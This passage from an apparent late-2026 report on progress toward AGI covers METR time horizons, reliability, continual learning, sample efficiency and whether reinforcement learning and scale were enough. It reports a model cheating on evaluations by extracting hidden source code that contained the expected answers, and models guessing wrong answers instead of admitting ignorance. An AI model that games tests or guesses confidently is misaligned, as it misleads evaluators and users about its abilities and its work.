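| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The horizon grew 26-fold in the sixteen months after o1's full release, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

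METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

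Tenfold increases in AI time horizons also aren't all equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 less impressive than it looks, and the progress since then more impressive than it looks.

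By the spring of 2026 METR was running out of long tasks. It considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and the true horizon for Mythos Preview could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested the same way. For example, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

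Measurements on real work give much lower numbers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures published by Google and OpenAI on tasks their own staff gave to AI. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend would give 41 and 33 times those lengths. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for people new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

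Even so, agents are improving at real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work and held them to a higher standard, the quality it would expect of an employee. None of them met it.

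### Reliability

Marcus included reliability in his criteria for AGI, and AI developers worried about it too. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if LLMs turned out to have little economic value, it would be because people still had to double-check everything.

METR finds that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to ten times shorter than those it completes half the time, and it sees no sign that this ratio is shrinking. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview to a 99% success rate gives tasks of about three and a half minutes, but this is only a rough indication. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more short tasks. Still, models have become more reliable on any particular task, because the whole curve has moved towards longer ones. GPT-4 would almost always have failed a 49-minute task that Opus 4.5 completed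 80% of the time.

Models also differ greatly in how often they reply that they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and, among those a model doesn't answer correctly, counts the share it answers wrongly instead of replying that it doesn't know. In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (both 2026). If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 24% of all questions, and one with a rate of 4% gives them to fewer than 2%.

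Invented facts were one of the main complaints about GPT-4. The gap between 59% and 4% suggests that developers can now largely prevent them, but that some have prioritized other things. Training can reward guessing over admitting ignorance, because a guess is sometimes right. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may be a similar problem, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them.

### Learning on the job

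In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that continual learning was the most important thing LLMs lacked. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks that involve only language. A human editor might start out no better, but would improve a lot over six months by noticing what the audience likes and working out why something failed, while the LLM would be no better than on its first day.

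Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions are. Patel concluded that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at that point, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

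An agent can retain what it learns in two ways, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) combines in one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent stores outside them, such as notes and past conversations, and e is its latest experience. U is the procedure that uses all three to update θ, s or both. Human learning changes the brain, which is more like changing θ than s. Most current agents change only s.

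Some of Patel's readers expected developers to update the weights. An *AI 2027* co-author imagined companies training their models on recent work every week, and later every day, and gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be speeding up research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thought AI was just worse at judging its own work and needed more examples. Greenblatt also thought that learning usually wasn't the main problem, and that agents failed at three-hour programming tasks because they got confused.

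The other reply is that notes and long contexts can do the same job. Patel's experience partly supports this. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs, the LLM began to make good suggestions for the next one, though it retained none of this when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tries to address this by summarising a session that has become too long. Patel found that it would then undo an improvement made earlier in the session, because the summary left out the reason for it.

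Li and colleagues tested the value of notes directly. They used 20 games with rules that nobody could guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each agent played a game five or ten times with its weights fixed, and the researchers compared its early and late scores on a scale that makes results comparable across games. Claude Opus 5's score fell by 5 points without memory of earlier attempts and rose by 11 with complete records. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gained 0.3 points without memory and 17 with it.

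Their results also support Patel's complaint about summaries. Kimi K3 did better with complete records than with any method that reduced them to rules or lessons. After a single failure in a game about making gems, one such method gave Opus 5 advice to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. But Opus 5 scored higher with two of these methods than with complete records.

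*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These results are little evidence of whether the agent learned as it worked. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish about 23% of the tasks and pass about 45% of all the assignments, without learning or forgetting anything. But if the later assignments are harder, the agent may have learned just enough to offset the added difficulty.

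*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that methods which distil experience into a model's weights build up knowledge more steadily, but are slow to take in new facts or replace outdated ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that an agent with fixed weights can learn from the feedback it gets in ordinary use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) recommends studying weight updates and notes together, since reinforcement learning can teach an agent to use its notes better.

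Notes are a risk for an agent that does many kinds of work. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out that every change the agent makes for one task also affects the tasks that follow. A lesson that helps with one client's accounts could be wrong for the next client's. None of this work comes close to testing Patel's example of a video editor after six months.

### Sample efficiency

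Chollet, LeCun and Benson-Tilsen all complained that AI needs far more practice or data than people do. The complaint covers both how much data training a model takes and how quickly the trained model learns something new.

Finished models now learn some new things about as quickly as people. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, and Li and colleagues compared models with human players on their text games:

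| Player | Highest score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Five best people, on average | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached a higher peak score than any agent. Those people tried more varied strategies, while agents tended to stick with one that partly worked. The researchers chose the best people by their highest scores, so the comparison of peaks favours them. Opus 5.5 had a better average score than the best person and gained slightly more from its attempts. The games are text-only, which suits an LLM.

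There has been no comparable progress in reducing the data needed for training. Benson-Tilsen's prediction about training on 300 times less data still stands, because the small models that learned from little text or a thousand puzzles are far less capable than the leading ones. Patel thought the need for data would matter most for using a computer through its screen, because the internet contains no large collection of recorded computer work to learn from.

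### Perception and physical skill

Models are much better at vision than they were when enlarging a grid could make o1-mini fail. Vision errors still caused most of the mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* late in 2026, but the best models made few mistakes on a single try.

Physical skill has lagged further behind. Betker allowed one to two years for embodiment, a period that ended in June 2026. In the Tufts experiment published that year, purely neural robot models usually failed even with three blocks. The hybrid that did well needed a planner that engineers had added, though this was only one laboratory's test. Driverless taxis show that a machine can become good enough at one physical job after many years of work, but not that a single system can learn to cook, wire a house and look after a child.

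The usual measures of AI don't test physical skill. METR's tasks, FrontierMath and the freelance projects are all done on a computer, so scores on them could keep rising for years while robots stayed clumsy.

### Obstacles and differences

An ability that people have and AI lacks is an obstacle to AGI only if the definition requires it or if nothing else can substitute for it. For example, Morris and colleagues don't require physical skill, so under their definition lacking it makes AI different from people but isn't an obstacle to AGI. The harder Metaculus question, however, requires a robot that can build a model car.

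Continual learning is a less clear case because notes can replace some of it. The saxophone comparison is unfair to LLMs in one way, because a student can't turn written advice into finger movements without practice, while examples in an LLM's context affect its output directly. An AI editor could store every clip that Patel had accepted or rejected as examples, and nobody would have to explain what was wrong with the rejected ones.

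An agent that relies on notes can accumulate more than it can read at once. If a job produces 5,000 words a day that are worth remembering, the notes will exceed 600,000 words after six months, several times what Claude 3 could take in at once. Longer contexts help, but eventually the agent has to select or summarise, which is where Patel saw things go wrong. Notes are therefore probably enough for a job that a newcomer can learn from a good handbook and a file of past cases, but the lack of continual learning still looks like an obstacle for jobs that take years to learn.

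Poor sample efficiency in training is more likely to be just a difference from human learning than an obstacle to AGI. Greenblatt put a human brain's lifetime computing at about 3 × 10^23 operations and expected training runs of 10^27 before long, which is over 3,000 times as much. Developers with that much computing can make up for inefficient learning. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people. If it did match their efficiency with the same amount of computing, it would be far beyond human level. Patel makes a similar point about continual learning, since copies of a model that had it could do every kind of job and pool what they learned. Fully solving either problem would take AI well past most definitions of AGI.

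Reliability is harder to do without. People can check an AI's work, but checking costs money, and a system that needs checking lacks the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

| Obstacle | State in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | Largely removed | Models solve the kinds of puzzle that defeated them in 2024, and some prove famous conjectures; they still plan badly at times |
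| Original discovery in mathematics | Largely removed | AI settled the invariant subspace problem with a new construction and had a large part in two other famous proofs |
| Judging research | Partly removed | Models choose experiments well when they see the results, but barely beat a coin at comparing proposals |
| Long tasks | Partly removed | The time horizon rose from 40 minutes to about 17 hours, but agents manage far shorter tasks in real work |
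| Reliability | Partly removed | Some models rarely guess, but others guess about half the time, and high success rates still require much shorter tasks |
| Learning on the job | Partly removed | Notes produce real improvement over a few attempts; nobody has shown months of it |
| Sample efficiency in use | Partly removed | Models match good human players at some new games, mostly simple ones |
| Sample efficiency in training | Still open | No leading model has learned from anything like the amount a person reads |
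| Perception | Partly removed | Vision is much better than in 2024 but still causes most mistakes on easy questions |
| Physical skill | Still open | Robots do particular jobs, but no single system has shown general skill |

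## Whether the progress of 2025 and 2026 needed new ideas

Developers removed or reduced most of those obstacles within two years. This supports the ideas reading only if they used methods that already existed. Could the methods known by the end of 2024 have produced a system as capable as GPT-6 Astra, given two more years of chips, data and engineering?

Even if the ideas known by 2024 were enough to build the systems of 2026, that wouldn't prove they were enough for AGI. Nobody has shown that Astra meets the more demanding definitions of AGI, and meeting them could still require an idea that no one has had. Finding that the 2026 systems needed new ideas would weaken the claim much more than the opposite finding would support it, because ideas that weren't enough for those systems were hardly enough for AGI. The only remaining defence would be that the old methods would eventually have been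 enough, with more time and computing power.

### What counts as a new idea

The answer depends on how big a change has to be before it counts as an idea. A rough scale has three levels:

- More of the same: developers run a known procedure with more computing power, data or time.
- Refinement: they make a known method cheaper or more stable, or extend it to new tasks. A good team that knew the method would know roughly what to look for.
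- New principle: the model learns from something that earlier methods couldn't use at any affordable scale.

The claim that this progress needed no new ideas is only interesting if it allows refinement of existing methods but rules out new principles. Developers refine their methods all the time, so a claim that also ruled out refinement would have been false by mid-January 2025.

### Learning from checked answers

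The hardest advance to place on this scale is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training behind o1. In a common version it works like this:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers software can check.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. It chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The software gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
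4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same problem.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely.
6. The updated model tries again, usually on new problems.

The comparison in step 4 uses a formula that DeepSeek published in February 2024:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

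If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore only works on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

OpenAI has never published the details of o1. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who helped start that line of research, gave a similar description of how o1 and DeepSeek-R1 "ostensibly" work. In his description, the model may produce hundreds of thousands of thoughts or actions before its solution is graded, and that one grade then provides the training signal for every step.

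The basic idea is older than o1. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on it. OpenAI had made something similar work at scale by September 2024. DeepSeek published its training method for R1 in January 2025, and reported that similar training, without any human examples of reasoning, had raised a model's score on a high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%.

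Whether o1 used a new principle depends on whether it is judged by what it made possible or by its novelty. It let a model learn from its own successes on a large scale, but it refined work from 2022. Either way, the method was in use before the end of 2024, so under the ideas reading, it can count as an idea that already existed.

### What developers added afterwards

The simplest addition was more computing power. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported using ten times as much for training as before, and performance was still improving. By late 2025, Sutskever had read that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Reinforcement learning can easily use that much, because long attempts take a lot of it and the model learns relatively little from each one.

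Work on pre-training also continued. OpenAI attributes Astra to "years of research and big bets" in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model do what people intend). The Decoder reports that Greg Brockman described an earlier model, GPT-5.5, as the result of two years of research. GPT-5.5 came out in the spring of 2026, so some of that research must have begun around 2024.

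Agent training uses the same loop, except that an attempt includes actions such as opening files, running programs and clicking buttons. Developers have to build an "environment", a practice workplace with tasks and a way to score them. Sutskever hears that every company has a team producing new ones. Building environments takes a lot of labour, but a team that understood o1 would have known to try this kind of training.

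Running thousands of copies of a model at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, is more of the same if each copy works alone. Getting them to divide up a proof and use one another's results takes at least some refinement. Memory between steps has also improved, but the OpenAI settings that helped on ARC-AGI-3 leave the weights unchanged, so they aren't a new way of learning.

Here is where these advances fall on the scale, along with two that developers may still need:

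| Advance | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Mostly more of the same | Both learned to predict text, with far more computing power for GPT-4 |
| Verifiable rewards at scale, 2024 | New principle, or a refinement of work from 2022 | The model learns from its own successes |
| Larger reinforcement-learning runs | More of the same | The loop doesn't change |
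| Agent training | Refinement | The loop now covers actions as well as text |
| Teams of agents | More of the same, or refinement | It depends on how closely the copies cooperate |
| Retained reasoning and condensed history | Refinement | The model sees more of its own past but learns in the same way |
| Grading an attempt before it ends | Refinement | It would make reinforcement learning more efficient |
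| Lasting learning from months in a job | Possibly a new principle | Nobody has shown it |

Sutskever expects "value functions" to become useful. A value function would warn a model partway through a task that something had gone wrong, much as a chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. But he also says that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, only more slowly, so it counts here as a refinement.

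He finds the boundary blurry himself. When discussing a more productive way to use the same computers, he asked, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

### Whether the training adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model gained in pre-training, the improvements should eventually stop, and developers will then need another idea. If it adds new abilities, developers may be able to keep improving models this way for much longer.

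Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave the same problems to models before and after the training and let each model try k times, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

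A model that solves a problem on 2% of its tries has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Training might raise that rate to 60%. This would look like a new ability on an ordinary test, which allows one try per problem, but would barely change the score on a test that allows 256.

The trained models did better with one try, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of tries increased. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues also read some of the reasoning to check that the successes weren't lucky guesses. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but also made their solutions less varied.

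Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result in *ProRL* (2025) by training for longer and on more kinds of task. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the original model failed on every attempt and the trained one succeeded on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weak, and smaller in mathematics, where it was already fairly good.

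The answer seems to depend on how long the training lasts and what it covers. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so applying either result to Astra is risky.

The difference between drawing out an ability and adding one may also matter less on long problems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and an untrained model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof less than once in 10^30 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 99% per step, it completes the proof about 37% of the time. The model could already do each step, but no number of retries would ever have produced the proof. (This assumes the steps are independent, as in Todd's 20-step example.)

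### Computing power and better algorithms

Other researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from computing power and how much from better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the computing power needed to predict text to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. They still attributed 60–95% of the overall improvement to growth in computing power.

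Algorithms have a bigger share in Benjamin Todd's figures. If computing power grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, algorithms account for log 3 / log 12, or about 44%, of the growth in effective computing power.

Neither figure shows how many new principles there were, since many small refinements could add up to the same gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models, added others from published work, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the additional gain they could explain came from a single change, the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with model size.

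This makes it hard to separate scale from ideas. The transformer helped much less on the computers of 2017 than on those of 2023, so part of its benefit came from the computers. The evidence also gives some support to people like Benson-Tilsen, because one large idea mattered more than a long list of small ones. But these studies stop in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they don't cover reasoning models or agents.

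### Sutskever's age of research

By November 2025 Sutskever thought the age of scaling had given way to a new age of research, in which ideas were scarce again. He told Patel that there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Companies had all done the same thing, he said, because scaling was a safe investment.

He argued that people in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to prove them. Since then, computers have stopped being the main limit on research. The original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips, equal to perhaps two of today's. He didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

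Sutskever thinks the main thing models lack is generalisation, the ability to apply what they have learned to something different. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first. He suspects that companies make this worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

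People also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, though neither existed for most of human evolution. He takes this as a sign that people have a better general way of learning, not just useful instincts. On the scale above, that would be a new principle. He said he had opinions about what it was but couldn't discuss them freely.

Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors, so he benefits if ideas matter more than chips. But he had a part in the first reasoning models, so his doubts about them deserve more weight than an outsider's.

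The opposing view is that the current approach can still go much further. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 to become the basis for better reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for o1 and o3. Leaps followed within months in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3.

The results so far don't refute Sutskever, because they mostly concern tasks with checkable answers, where he expected scaling to work. After the interview he explained that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reports. That makes his view hard to test. A model that learned an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee, without a new training method, would be good evidence against him.

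### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress also sped up, at least at one company. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

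The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

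That is 80% of the *increase* in speed. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI help accounts for 0.72 of the added 0.9, or about 38% of Anthropic's progress in October. By this arithmetic, progress without AI help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

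OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts progress on a similar index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two periods overlap, which would hide part of any acceleration.

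OpenAI's agents have improved at research tasks of all lengths. Besides the rise to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a rise from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Type of task | Tasks the agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
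| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models don't necessarily explain the whole rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people stepped in to help at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

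Most of this is engineering, which should continue if the ideas reading is right. If AI lets a laboratory make two years' worth of refinements in one, the pace of progress can double without any new principle. METR's result is therefore compatible with the ideas reading, but it would look much the same if Anthropic had found a new principle and AI had helped put it into practice.

### When a model contributes the idea

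Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers said when the company asked them who had come up with the main ideas behind its latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea and said that models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said they had come up with the main idea alone, but that it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

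Suppose that a later model, built entirely with the methods of 2024, discovers how to learn on the job. Strictly, the ideas reading would then be false, because an essential idea was missing in 2024. But its supporters could reasonably feel they had been right, because developers would have needed only scale and engineering to build the model that found the missing idea.

This suggests a weaker version of the ideas reading, in which the ideas of 2024 were enough to build an AI that could find any others AGI needs. Demski's case for short timelines comes close to it. The weaker version has to exclude ideas that people contribute along the way. Otherwise one could claim that the essential ideas existed in 1956, since researchers who started with those eventually found the others.

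OpenAI's interviews don't yet support the weaker version, because people still supplied most of the ideas. But they do show that it is getting harder to separate people's ideas from the models'. When a researcher has an idea and an agent makes the change that gets it to work, there may be no useful answer to whose idea it was. One of the pre-training researchers claimed to be better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

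### What the laboratories keep secret

We can only place an advance on the scale above if somebody has described it. OpenAI hasn't explained what its "big bets" on Astra were, and its researchers' core ideas could be refinements or something larger. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR could not publish it. That evidence is close to what we would need to test the ideas reading. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal by arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap".

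The lack of any publicly known new principle since 2024 is only modest evidence that there wasn't one. In December 2024, for example, ARC Prize had to guess how o3 worked even after testing it.

The case that the methods of 2024 were enough is strongest in mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in both fields, the 2024 training loop suits them almost perfectly, and developers have greatly increased the computing power they use for it. Larger training runs, better environments and thousands of parallel attempts could plausibly explain most of the improvement. It is less clear that they explain Astra's skill at unfamiliar games, because outsiders don't know whether Astra learned to write its symbolic notes through ordinary reinforcement learning.
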